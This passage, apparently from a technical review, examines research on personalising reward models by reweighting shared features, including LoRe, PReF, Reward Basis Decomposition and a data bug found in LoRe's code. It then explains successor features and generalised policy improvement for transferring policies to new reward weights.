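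The simulation is also easier than the real problem in two other ways. First, every user gives all 13 properties weights of the same size, so users differ only in which properties they like or dislike. This leaves out cases like a developer who values both helpfulness and harmlessness and wants to change their weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6). Second, the held-out users care about the same 13 properties as the training raters, so none of them needs a feature that the network had no reason to learn from the raters' data.

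### Would an ordinary reward model's features have done as well?

The most important comparison for reuse is with an ordinary reward model, trained without rater IDs, whose last layer is refit for each new user. Barreto and colleagues tried this and a nonlinear alternative based on earlier work by Park and colleagues. The alternative freezes the language model and learns a small network of 3 or 5 hidden layers on top of it, together with the users' weights.

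| Model | Comparisons per new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, not adapted | none | 62.6% |
| Ordinary reward model, last layer refitted | 10 | 62.9% |
| Small network of 3 layers learned with the weights | 10 | 55.4% |
| Small network of 3 layers learned with the weights | 100 | 57.1% |
| Small network of 5 layers learned with the weights | 10 | 52.4% |
| Small network of 5 layers learned with the weights | 100 | 56.2% |
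| Reward-feature model, 32 features | 10 | 70.5% |

Refitting the last layer gained 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture the variation among users. The simulation's design makes this plausible. A rater likes each property with probability 0.7 and dislikes it with probability 0.3, so the average weight on each of the 13 properties is 0.4. A model that ignores rater IDs is therefore trained towards a score that weights every property equally. A network trained this way can retain the sum of two properties without retaining their difference.

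But the two models differ in more than their training labels. Refitting the ordinary model meant estimating 1,024 weights from 10 comparisons, while the reward-feature model required only 32. Many settings of 1,024 weights fit ten comparisons perfectly, and most of them would predict new choices badly even if the features contained all the necessary information. The refitting was also short, with about 384 updates per user at a learning rate of 0.00001. With plain gradient descent, these updates could move the weights by at most about 0.004 times the largest difference in features, so the refitted layers may have stayed close to where they started. The reward-feature model did adapt under the same limits, so Barreto and colleagues may still be right, but the experiment doesn't separate their explanation from these alternatives.

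The results of Luo and colleagues also count against the strong reading. They used frozen features from existing reward models and gained up to 19 points from five comparisons, but they only had to weight 100 fixed heads. Both findings could hold if an ordinary reward model often keeps much of the necessary variation, but a handful of comparisons is too few to locate it among a thousand or more numbers. PCA or training on identified raters would then have to narrow the search first. The users also had different preferences, and a taste for humour or scientific rigour may survive ordinary preference training better than a taste for vowels.

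A fairer test would reduce both models to 32 directions and fit the weights to convergence, first on 10 comparisons and then on thousands. If the ordinary model still failed with thousands, its features would lack the information in a form that a linear head can use. If it caught up with the other model, its features would contain the information, but 10 comparisons would be too few to find it.

The nonlinear versions did worse than no adaptation. Barreto and colleagues suggest that these versions have too many parameters for 10 comparisons, though using 100 comparisons helped only a little. The score is still a weighted sum of what the small network computes, so this result isn't evidence about nonlinear heads.

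Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o performed at about chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt and asked to predict the next one. Preferences about vowels and alliteration are unlike anything these 2024 models were trained to judge. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, they reached 62% and 64% accuracy, but Gemini did no better with the ten examples than without them.

In a comparison with variational preference learning, which compresses a user's past choices into a vector that conditions the reward model, the two methods scored almost the same, at 61.6% against 61.5%. The four raters in that test had also supplied training data, so the test doesn't measure transfer to new people.

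### From simulated users to reward models as raters

Barreto and colleagues next checked whether the better predictions lead to better responses. Two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, each generated 20 responses to every test prompt. The ordinary reward model and the reward-feature model, which was adapted with 30 comparisons, each selected one response from up to 40 candidates, and the response with the higher true score from the simulated user won. The reward-feature model won more often at every number of candidates, and its share of wins grew with that number. The candidates came from different language models than the responses in its training data, so the comparison also tests whether the features work on responses from new models.

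In their last experiment, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as raters, so they no longer controlled the raters' preferences. They used eight models for UltraFeedback and ten for another dataset, PersonalLLM. Developers had trained these models on human preferences, so each one approximates the average opinion of a group of people. In each round, the researchers trained the features on all but one of the reward models and used 50 comparisons to adapt to the one left out. The reward-feature model matched or significantly outperformed both the ordinary model and its refitted version in most cases.

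Nobody designed these preferences to be weighted sums of 13 properties, so the result is better evidence that shared linear features exist outside a simulation. Reward models agree a great deal, so Barreto and colleagues removed every example on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority. This makes the advantage over the ordinary model harder to interpret, because knowing the individual rater would matter less on typical prompts, where most raters agree. Training on seven or nine raters can also reveal at most seven or nine independent directions of preference.

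Barreto and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with real people, because averaging over a group hides much of the disagreement within it. They may well be right, but real people's choices are also noisier than a reward model's.

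## Does reweighting predict real people's preferences?

Tests with simulated users and reward models can't show whether real people have stable personal weights on shared features. The papers on LoRe and PReF, two methods built like the reward-feature model, reported large gains for new users after a handful of comparisons. In a later experiment that separated shared weights from personal ones, the personal weights made no measurable improvement on human data.

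### LoRe

*LoRe*, a workshop paper on low-rank reward modelling by Bose, Xiong and colleagues, uses 4,096 numbers per response from a frozen Skywork reward model. The method learns a linear map from these numbers to a few features, along with one set of weights per rater. For a new user, it keeps the map and fits only the weights.

LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. This stops the weights from growing without limit when a user has answered only a few questions, but it also means that no user can directly penalise a feature that another user rewards. To represent opposite preferences, the features must include one for each direction.

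Bose and colleagues used three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a random mixture of ten reward models. Reddit TLDR contains paid workers' choices between two summaries of a post, and 40 workers made enough choices to include. PRISM comes from 1,500 participants in 75 countries who talked with 21 language models and rated their responses. The researchers trained on half the people in each dataset and adapted to the other half. The table compares LoRe with a single linear head fitted to everybody's choices on the same frozen numbers.

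| Data | Comparisons per new user | Accuracy of one shared head | Accuracy of LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| TLDR, 100 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TLDR, 150 comparisons per training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

On PRISM, adapting with four comparisons improved predictions by ten percentage points, and predictions were as good for new users as for the raters in the training data. This is surprising because in the simulation by Barreto and colleagues, a model adapted with five comparisons was still worse than an ordinary reward model, even though the simulated users never made mistakes.

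The TLDR gain is smaller and depends on the amount of training data. When each training rater supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, the shared head improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5, so LoRe's lead fell from 6.2 points to 2.4. The shared head probably overfitted in the smaller run, where it had to fit 4,096 weights to 2,000 comparisons. Some of LoRe's lead may therefore come from a weak baseline rather than from differences between people. A better baseline would give every new user the average of the training raters' LoRe weights.

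The same problem arises with a later method, introduced in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026). It also scores responses with a weighted sum of shared features, but its starting weights are trained so that a few steps of adaptation work well for many users. *One Adapts to Any* reports consistent gains over earlier methods. However, all users share the starting weights, so the method could score higher than LoRe because those weights are better, even if adapting them to each user adds little.

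### PReF and its test with people

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which lets weights be positive or negative and penalizes their squared size. Training starts from a table with one row per user, one column per pair of responses, and the user's choice in each cell. Singular value decomposition approximates this table with a few factors per user and per pair. Training then refines these starting values with the Bradley–Terry loss. Without them, results varied much more between training runs.

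PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new user. After each answer it computes the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ + βI,

where the sum is over the pairs answered so far, p is the predicted probability of preferring one response, and β is the strength of the penalty. It then looks for a pair with a large value of ΔφᵀH⁻¹Δφ, which measures how uncertain the prediction for that pair still is.

Suppose a user has compared only one pair, in which one response was one unit more helpful and one unit more harmless than the other, so Δφ = (1, 1). With β = 0.1 and weights near zero, the uncertainty is six times as large for the difference (1, −1) as for (1, 1). PReF therefore next shows the user a pair in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. In tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

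The table of choices is useful only if many people judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simulate 50 raters per pair, using profiles that the real participants had filled in. They also built a dataset called Attributes, in which GPT-4o plays 84 users with two traits each, such as a taste for concise and formal answers. PReF did much better than a single reward model on both datasets, and in the PRISM version ten answers from a user gave better results than the system prompt that the participant had written. But GPT-4o was standing in for people in these tests, and a simulated rater who consults a written profile before every choice is probably more consistent than the person who wrote it.

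The PReF study with people is more informative. It had 28 volunteers according to the main text, or 25 according to the appendix, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF estimated the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using features learned from the simulated Attributes users. In the other 15 pairs, one response was GPT-4o's default answer and the other was a personalised version. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

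This is direct evidence about responses. A reward model's accuracy is a poor substitute for it, as *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) also found across three datasets and four model sizes.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the personal weights, though. To make the personalised version, GPT-4o rewrote its default answer many times with random pairs of traits, and PReF picked the rewrite that scored highest for that volunteer. If most volunteers liked, say, more confident or more engaging answers, one shared set of weights could also have picked winning rewrites. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test rewrites picked for an average user. They found that some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time while others were close to indifferent, and suggest that the features covered too few attributes to help everyone.

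### Separating the shared weights from the personal ones

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, supplies the missing comparison. It writes each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is the user's own deviation. If the shared weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are (0.7, 0.3), a user with weights (0.8, 0.2) has a deviation of (0.1, −0.1). Training fits the features and both sets of weights together, with separate penalties on the shared and personal parts. Setting every δ_u to zero afterwards shows how much the personal part contributed.

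The experiments used frozen features from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. The PRISM data included 1,029 users, with a median of 15 test pairs each. The experiments also used 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, with a median of 225 pairs each.

On Community Alignment, the decomposition was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than Skywork's original head, which scored 64.0%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 points, where 0.19 is the spread between runs. A personal contribution of one point would have been about five times that spread. The result was the same without a penalty on the personal weights, so the penalty had not suppressed a useful signal. It was also the same for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs.

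To test adaptation, Eldagla and colleagues then trained on 140 of the users, froze the features and shared weights, and fitted only δ_u for the other 60. The original head was right on 63.8% of these users' test pairs.

| Comparisons per new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
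| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Fitting personal weights never improved predictions of these people's preferences. The drop in accuracy at five comparisons might be chance, because there were only three runs and the margin of error was just as large.

Shared weights transferred well between people. The researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted one set of weights to each half. The weights from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the weights fitted to those people. So reweighting frozen features can work for a population, and the weights may not need adapting for a new member.

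Shared weights did not transfer between datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, while Skywork's original head scored 63.6% and the direction fitted to Community Alignment scored 70.5% in the same run. The two datasets differ in both raters and prompts, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the weights depend on.

The fitting method had a surprisingly large effect. In that run, ordinary logistic regression found a single direction that scored 64.9%, 5.6 points below the shared direction from the decomposition. Both are single directions in the same 4,096 dimensions, so logistic regression could in principle have found the shared one. The gap must come from differences in penalties, starting values and stopping rules. It is more than twice LoRe's lead over a shared linear head in the larger TLDR run.

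### The fault in LoRe's data

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code on the same data as their own method. On Community Alignment, LoRe scored 3.2 points below Skywork's original head. It fitted 99.5% of the training pairs but correctly predicted only 61% of the test pairs, so it had mostly memorised the training data.

They also found a bug in the data preparation code, which stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected text therefore reached the reward model with brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A model could use this formatting to pick any user's preferred response, in both training and test pairs. When the researchers formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original head's.

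According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that this bug affected the accuracies in the LoRe paper. Bose and colleagues do not seem to have published a correction.

It is unclear how much of the published gain came from the bug. The released code reached 98% with the bug in place, compared with 71% in the paper's PRISM results. A single linear head could also have learned to detect brackets, yet it scored only 61% for new users in the same table. The published experiment therefore probably differed from the released code in some other way. The description of the bug concerns conversation data and gives no corrected figure for TLDR or PersonalLLM. Until someone reruns those experiments, the ten-point gain on PRISM should not count as evidence, and the TLDR gain is weak evidence at best.

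### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A null result is informative only if the method would have detected personal preferences had they existed. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by planting such preferences.

In the first control, 60 simulated users with different likes and dislikes among ten concepts judged a common pool of 1,200 responses. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single shared direction was 52.2% accurate, while a user's own direction was 91.1% accurate. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 points more accurate than another user's. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this advantage was about zero.

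The control also shows that LoRe performs poorly with only one feature because it doesn't allow negative weights. Every user had to value that feature in the same direction, and LoRe scored 50.9%. The decomposition, which allows negative weights, scored 89.0%. With two features, LoRe scored 88.8% because it could learn a feature and its opposite.

For their second control, they planted opposite preferences in two groups of users, using the real PRISM responses. They removed any existing preference along one direction of the Skywork embeddings, which are vectors of numbers, and added an artificial one. With 15 pairs per user, test accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preferences to 83% with them. A user's own direction scored 88% and a shared one 57%.

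The planted signal was very strong, however: even the smaller of its reported sizes was half the length of a typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, any one direction would carry about 1/64 of its length, so the signal would be about 32 times the normal amount in a single direction. Real embeddings are not that even, but the control doesn't show that 15 pairs would reveal a faint preference.

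### Do people have too little stable disagreement?

One explanation for the null result is that people differ less in their choices than their ratings suggest. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how 1,394 PRISM participants used its rating scale from 0 to 100. He fitted each participant's ratings as

rating = α·(reward model's score) + β,

and pulled the estimates for each person towards the average, more strongly when that person's data were noisy. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%.

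The participants therefore differed in a lasting way, but accuracy at predicting which of two responses they preferred stayed at exactly 68.34%. A generous rater has a high β and a rater who uses the whole scale has a high α, but neither parameter changes which response scores higher. Part of the gain survived when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part came from knowing who tends to give high marks. Differences of this kind don't require new preference weights to rank responses for these people, but Raj did not test whether they also value different qualities.

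People's choices can also differ because individuals are inconsistent. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that even trained annotators agreed only moderately about which responses were well personalised, and that reward models' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings. These results could reflect personal preferences, but annotators would also agree only moderately if each were partly guessing. Telling these explanations apart requires having the same person judge the same pair again.

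### Were there too few labels?

PRISM has few labels per person, so its null result is weak evidence by itself. Community Alignment has many more labels per person, and reweighting didn't help its most prolific users either. This counts against a shortage of labels as the explanation, unless the differences between people are small.

Small differences between a user's weights and the shared weights would be hard to detect even with good data. Suppose a user's true weights rank one pair in ten differently from the shared weights. Most of these will be close pairs, where the two responses score almost the same, and the user might choose the response that is better by their own weights only 55% of the time. The shared weights would then predict the other 45% of those choices correctly. Because the ten-point gap applies to only a tenth of all pairs, knowing the user's weights perfectly would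 raise overall accuracy by one percentage point. The weights have to be estimated from the same inconsistent choices, and errors in that estimate could easily cancel the gain. Losses like those at five and ten comparisons are therefore to be expected.

More labels would help in that case, but the benefit would remain about one point. A developer would have to decide whether a gain of that size justifies asking each user hundreds of questions.

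### Had the embeddings already lost the distinctions?

The remaining explanation is that people do have stable personal preferences about qualities that Skywork's frozen embeddings no longer separate. This is possible because its training did not distinguish between raters.

Neither control can rule this out, because both build the preferences into the embeddings. In the simulation, Eldagla and colleagues measured each concept by projecting a response's embedding onto a direction, and defined a user's reward as a weighted sum of these projections. The span condition therefore held by construction, and the true weights predicted every choice. In the PRISM control, they added the signal directly to the embedding differences. This limitation is an inference from how the controls work; Eldagla and colleagues say more generally that they cannot exclude weaker or differently encoded preferences.

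Other evidence suggests that the embeddings retain at least some useful distinctions. When the researchers estimated a concept's direction separately from each half of the example texts, the two estimates nearly agreed, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. After they replaced overlapping concepts with stylistic ones, the twelve concepts amounted to about five independent directions. Luo and colleagues, who also reweighted frozen reward models, saw gains on benchmark categories.

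In LoRe's PersonalLLM experiment, simulated users took their preferences from ten other reward models, so nobody had deliberately built those preferences into Skywork's embeddings. If the seven-point gain holds up after a check for the formatting bug, the embeddings must contain much of what distinguishes those ten models. But reward models may resemble one another more than people do, and each test pair compared a user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, which probably made the preferences easier to predict.

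Retraining the whole network has predicted the average rater's choices only slightly better than using frozen embeddings. Raj fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pooled PRISM choices, and it predicted 64.0% of new users' choices. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single shared direction to frozen embeddings, which reached 63.3% on PRISM with a different split of the data. Neither method took into account who made each choice, so Raj's result can't show whether the embeddings lack something that matters only to some people.

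The most likely of the three explanations seems to be that personal preferences are weak and people choose inconsistently. This would account for both the null result on Community Alignment and the losses after a few comparisons. Two experiments could change that judgement. Researchers could simulate users with known preferences about the text, such as users who judge answers by counting adverbs or GPT-4o playing someone who likes formal answers, and test whether reweighting Skywork's embeddings recovers those preferences. They could also train the network itself on Community Alignment with rater identities. If personal weights then began to help on new people, the frozen embeddings would have been the obstacle.

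## How do successor features turn new weights into a choice of action?

New preference weights change the scores of outcomes, but an agent has to decide what to do now, and an action may pay off only many steps later. Successor features spare the agent most of the work of relearning this for each new set of weights. For each existing policy, they record how much of each feature the policy will collect in future on average, so a program can apply new weights to those totals directly. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method and tested it on navigation and a simulated robot arm. (André Barreto later led the work on the reward-feature model too.)

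### States, actions and values

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and receives a reward. In a navigation task, the state might be the agent's position and the objects it has picked up, and the actions are moves in four directions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The probabilities of moving between states are called the dynamics. When we use successor features, we assume that the dynamics stay fixed and only the reward changes.

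A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20.

The value of an action under a policy π is the expected discounted total from taking that action and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

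An agent that has learned Q^π can improve on π by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. But Q^π depends on the reward, so the agent can't directly reuse values learned for one set of weights with another.

### Why one set of totals works for all weights

Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ(s, a, s′). Then

Q^π(s, a) = E[w·φ₁ + γw·φ₂ + γ²w·φ₃ + …]
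= w·E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]
= w·ψ^π(s, a).

The vector ψ^π(s, a) holds the successor features. The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step and the reward is linear in the features. A nonlinear reward generally doesn't allow this.

For example, suppose a policy collects features of (1, 0) at the first step, (0, 1) at the second and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, its successor features are (1, 0.9). Its value is 0.98 under weights of (0.8, 0.2) and 0.92 under weights of (0.2, 0.8).

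The agent doesn't have to follow a policy to the end to learn ψ, because ψ satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the total from one state to the total from the next:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))].

In the example, the total from the second step on is (0, 1), so the total from the start is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.9). This calculation uses the ordinary equation for a value function, with features in place of rewards. Any algorithm that learns value functions can therefore learn ψ by learning one total per feature.

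Since ψ^π depends on the features, the dynamics and the policy, but not on w, the agent can compute the policy's value under any weights with one weighted sum. This evaluates the policy but does not change the agent's actions.

### Choosing actions from a library of policies

Generalised policy improvement uses a library of policies π₁ to πₙ, each with its own successor features ψ₁ to ψₙ. Given new weights w, the agent does the following in every state:

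1. For each library policy i and each available action a, it computes w·ψᵢ(s, a).
2. It takes the action with the highest result across all the policies.
3. It moves to the next state and repeats the comparison, which may now favour a different policy.

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the successor features and weights are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every starting state. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any library policy, and that value can't be lower than the value of following any one of them. So taking that action and then continuing with the best library policy is at least as good as following any single library policy from the start. The same argument applies to every later step. If different policies are best in different states, the resulting policy can be strictly better than all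 of them.

When the value estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), or 40ε at γ = 0.95. The agent takes the maximum over many estimates, so a single overestimate can determine its action. To limit this, Barreto and colleagues keep updating whichever successor features produced the highest value.

### How far can the result be from the best policy?

Being at least as good as the library isn't worth much if all the library policies are bad under the new weights. For a library whose policies are optimal for weights w₁ to wₙ, Barreto and colleagues also bound the gap to the optimal policy for w:

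Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max · minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Here Q* is the optimal value under the new weights and π is the policy from generalised policy improvement. The term minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the library has a policy. φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, so the product of φ_max and that distance is an upper limit on how much the reward for a single step can change. The last term, ε, is the largest error in the value estimates.

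The proof shows where the factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from. Moving from wⱼ to w changes each reward by at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖, so it changes a discounted total by at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖/(1 − γ). The 2 arises because the best achievable value may rise by that amount while the value of the old policy falls by it. The factor on ε comes from the guarantee for generalised policy improvement.

The bound depends on the scale of the weights, although the best policy doesn't. A policy that is optimal for (0.9, 0.1) is also optimal for (1.8, 0.2), but the two vectors are about 0.91 apart. A developer should therefore put all weights on the same scale before measuring distances.

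### An example with a missing policy

Suppose only three policies are possible, and a library contains the first two. The table shows each policy's expected feature totals from the starting state and its value under two sets of weights.

| Policy | Feature totals | Value at (0.9, 0.1) | Value at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the library | (4, 1) | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| B, in the library | (1, 4) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
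| C, absent | (3, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At (0.9, 0.1), the best library policy scores 3.7, the highest of all three policies. At (0.5, 0.5), library policies A and B both score 2.5, while policy C, which is not in the library, scores 3. If the weights sum to 1, C is the best of the three whenever the first weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. We cannot discover this by reweighting A's or B's totals, because those totals describe only what A and B do.

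The bound doesn't help much here. Suppose A was trained for (0.9, 0.1) and B for (0.1, 0.9), so the new weights are 0.57 away from both. With γ = 0.95 and feature vectors no longer than 1, the bound allows a loss of up to about 22.6, but no policy's total return could exceed 14.1. The actual gap between the best library policy and C is 0.5.

This example compares whole policies, but choosing state by state may narrow the gap. Suppose the task has two stages and no discounting, and the agent can switch between A and B after the first stage. Starting with A and then switching to B gives the same totals as C.

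| Policy | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 4) |
| A, then B | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

At weights of (0.51, 0.49), the agent starts by comparing 2.53 for A with 2.47 for B, and follows A. At the second stage, continuing with A would add 1.02 and switching to B would add 1.49, so it switches. Its total is 3, the same as C's. At (0.49, 0.51), however, B looks slightly better at the start and remains better at the second stage, so the agent follows B throughout and gets 2.53.

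The difference arises because each value in the comparison is calculated as if the agent will follow one library policy to the end, so the value of A's first action leaves out the gain from switching later. The agent could fix this by learning successor features for the combined policy and repeating the improvement, but that takes more training. If the first action committed the agent permanently to A or B, choosing state by state would not narrow the gap.

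### What happened in simple environments

Barreto and colleagues tested successor features with generalised policy improvement in a simulated area of four rooms containing 12 objects of three types. The agent had to reach a goal while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each type, for 250 tasks in all. The average return with this method was more than twice that of a method that tries out old policies and favours those that have scored well. That second method got about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning, which started afresh on each task.

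One version of the agent received features that predicted the reward exactly, while another learned its features from data on the first 20 tasks. The agent with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the exact features were zero except at an object or the goal, while the learned ones were active almost everywhere and gave the agent more to learn from. So features that represent the reward perfectly may be harder to learn from than approximate ones.

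In the second experiment, a robot arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. As it learned a training task, its performance also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on. The bound can't explain this improvement, because at the distance between the training and test tasks it is weaker than the limit that holds for any two policies. Each task had a weight of 1 on its own target and 0 on the rest, so every test task was √2 away from every training task. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, including those used for testing. The experiment shows that old policies can be useful for quite different weights, but only when the features already describe the new task.

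### Which policies should the library contain?

The bound is a reason to spread out the trained policies so that any likely w is close to the weights one of them was trained on. For example, an agent can store new successor features only if the current weights are further than some threshold from all the weights in the library. If memory is full, Barreto and colleagues suggest replacing the stored policy whose weights are nearest to the current ones. This works for a few features, but the number of policies needed to keep every w within a given distance grows exponentially with the number of features. With 32 features, a grid with just two values for each weight has about 4.3 billion points.

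Optimistic linear support instead trains at the weights where a new policy could add the most value. In the example, it would first train at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives policies A and B. They tie at (0.5, 0.5) with a value of 2.5. Since no policy can collect more than 4 of either feature, a new policy could be worth at most 4 there, a gain of 1.5. Training at that point finds C. A then ties with C at (2/3, 1/3), and B ties with C at (1/3, 2/3). Given the results so far, a new policy could gain at most 0.33 at either point. Two more training runs find nothing better, so the library is complete.

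*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes this as building a convex coverage set, a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighted sum. Alegre and colleagues combined the approach with successor features in 2022. This approach replaces a fixed grid with a targeted search, but each step still requires training a policy, and the number of ties to check can grow quickly with the number of features.

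Universal successor features, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the separate library entries with a single network. The network takes the preference weights w as an additional input and outputs ψ(s, a, w), the successor features of the policy that is optimal for w. For new weights, the agent picks the action with the highest w·ψ(s, a, w). If the network had learned this function perfectly, the agent would have followed policy C at (0.5, 0.5). In practice, the network has to generalise from the many different weights used in training.

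*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of error that explain the trade-off between a library of policies and universal successor features. Inference error arises when the library lacks the right policy, reward error when the features can't express the reward, and approximation error when the learned successor features are inaccurate. Universal successor features remove inference error but tend to increase approximation error.

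The comparison used a grid of 104 squares, small enough to compute every error exactly. Each feature marked one block of squares, so more features meant smaller blocks. As features were added, reward error eventually fell to zero for both methods. The library's inference error rose because a fixed number of policies had to cover a growing space of weights. Universal successor features had no inference error but a much larger approximation error, which also grew with the number of features. The two methods had similar total errors. Adding features therefore makes more rewards expressible but also gives the agent more behaviour to learn.

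### Which features suit unknown rewards?

If the features can't express the new reward, the agent behaves as if the reward were the nearest weighted sum of those features. Di Ventura and colleagues show that an error of up to δ in each step's reward adds at most 2δ/(1 − γ) to the loss. At γ = 0.95, an error of 0.05 at each step could add up to 2. Training more policies doesn't reduce this part of the loss.

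Ollivier asks which features would be best for a developer who knows almost nothing about future rewards. He considers three families of rewards: random rewards everywhere, a single random goal, and rewards of random size scattered over a few states. For all three, the best features are the reward functions with the largest advantages relative to their own size. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the reference policy's average action in the same state. A quantity that the agent's choices can't affect has no advantage, so it makes a useless feature however much it varies.

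The best features also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In deterministic environments with γ close to 1, they vary slowly across the environment, so in a building they might distinguish rooms before individual squares. With γ close to 0, they capture differences over short distances. Ollivier also proves that the average size of the errors in the Bellman equation, a natural measure of quality, depends only on the number of independent features, so a developer can't use it to tell which features will lead to better behaviour.

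Like Ollivier's formula for the performance lost to the residual, these results hold approximately under a strong KL penalty. He doesn't provide an algorithm for learning the features. The results also assume a developer who knows less about people's rewards than most developers do. A developer with preference data from many raters has evidence about which rewards people actually have, and should probably favour features that express those.

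Experiments by Chen and colleagues support using such knowledge. The researchers started with forward-backward representations, which learn features from how states follow one another rather than from a given list and can in theory express any reward. On simulated robots with objectives such as speed and low energy use, the standard version performed poorly. It did much better after they directed its training towards weighted sums of the actual objectives and added a loss based on the observed rewards.

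They also trained this modified version on only a few sets of weights: one for each objective alone and one with equal weights, which makes four sets for a robot with three objectives. On weights from the whole range, it performed almost as well as after full training, while the two strongest competing methods got notably worse. A version trained on a hopping robot with two objectives also transferred without retraining to tasks with three and four objectives, including jump height. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen sets of weights can be enough, at least for weighted sums of a few objectives in simulation.

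### When the environment changes as well

Successor features become inaccurate if the dynamics change, even when the reward features and weights are right. In a conversation, for example, the user's replies are part of the dynamics. If a new group of users reacts differently to the same answer, the old successor features no longer predict what will follow.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend the method to this case by also writing the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of features. The agent receives one set of weights for the reward and another for the dynamics. Their bound has the same reward term as Barreto and colleagues' bound, plus penalties for the mismatch in dynamics. One penalty depends on the library policy whose dynamics differ most from the new ones, since an inaccurate estimate for any policy can determine the action. This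 penalty grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, so errors about the dynamics can greatly reduce performance over long horizons.

They tested the method on a three-by-four grid with a good exit, a bad exit and a penalty for each step. The agent sometimes slipped sideways when it moved. They trained it on four combinations of step penalty and slipperiness, then tested it on 620 combinations in the same range. The table shows how often each method chose the optimal action, averaged over states and test settings, and the average error in its value estimates.

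| Method | Optimal actions | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Same method, trained only on changes in dynamics | 91.3% | 0.263 |
| Same method, trained only on changes in reward | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Universal successor features | 86.7% | 0.131 |

Universal successor features and the full method were trained in the same four environments, so the comparison is fair. But on such a small grid, the 6.9-point gap between them is less than one square on average, and the spreads of 7.1 and 7.8 points overlap. The agent also received the true weights for both the reward and the dynamics during this test, which removes much of the difficulty of adapting to a real change.

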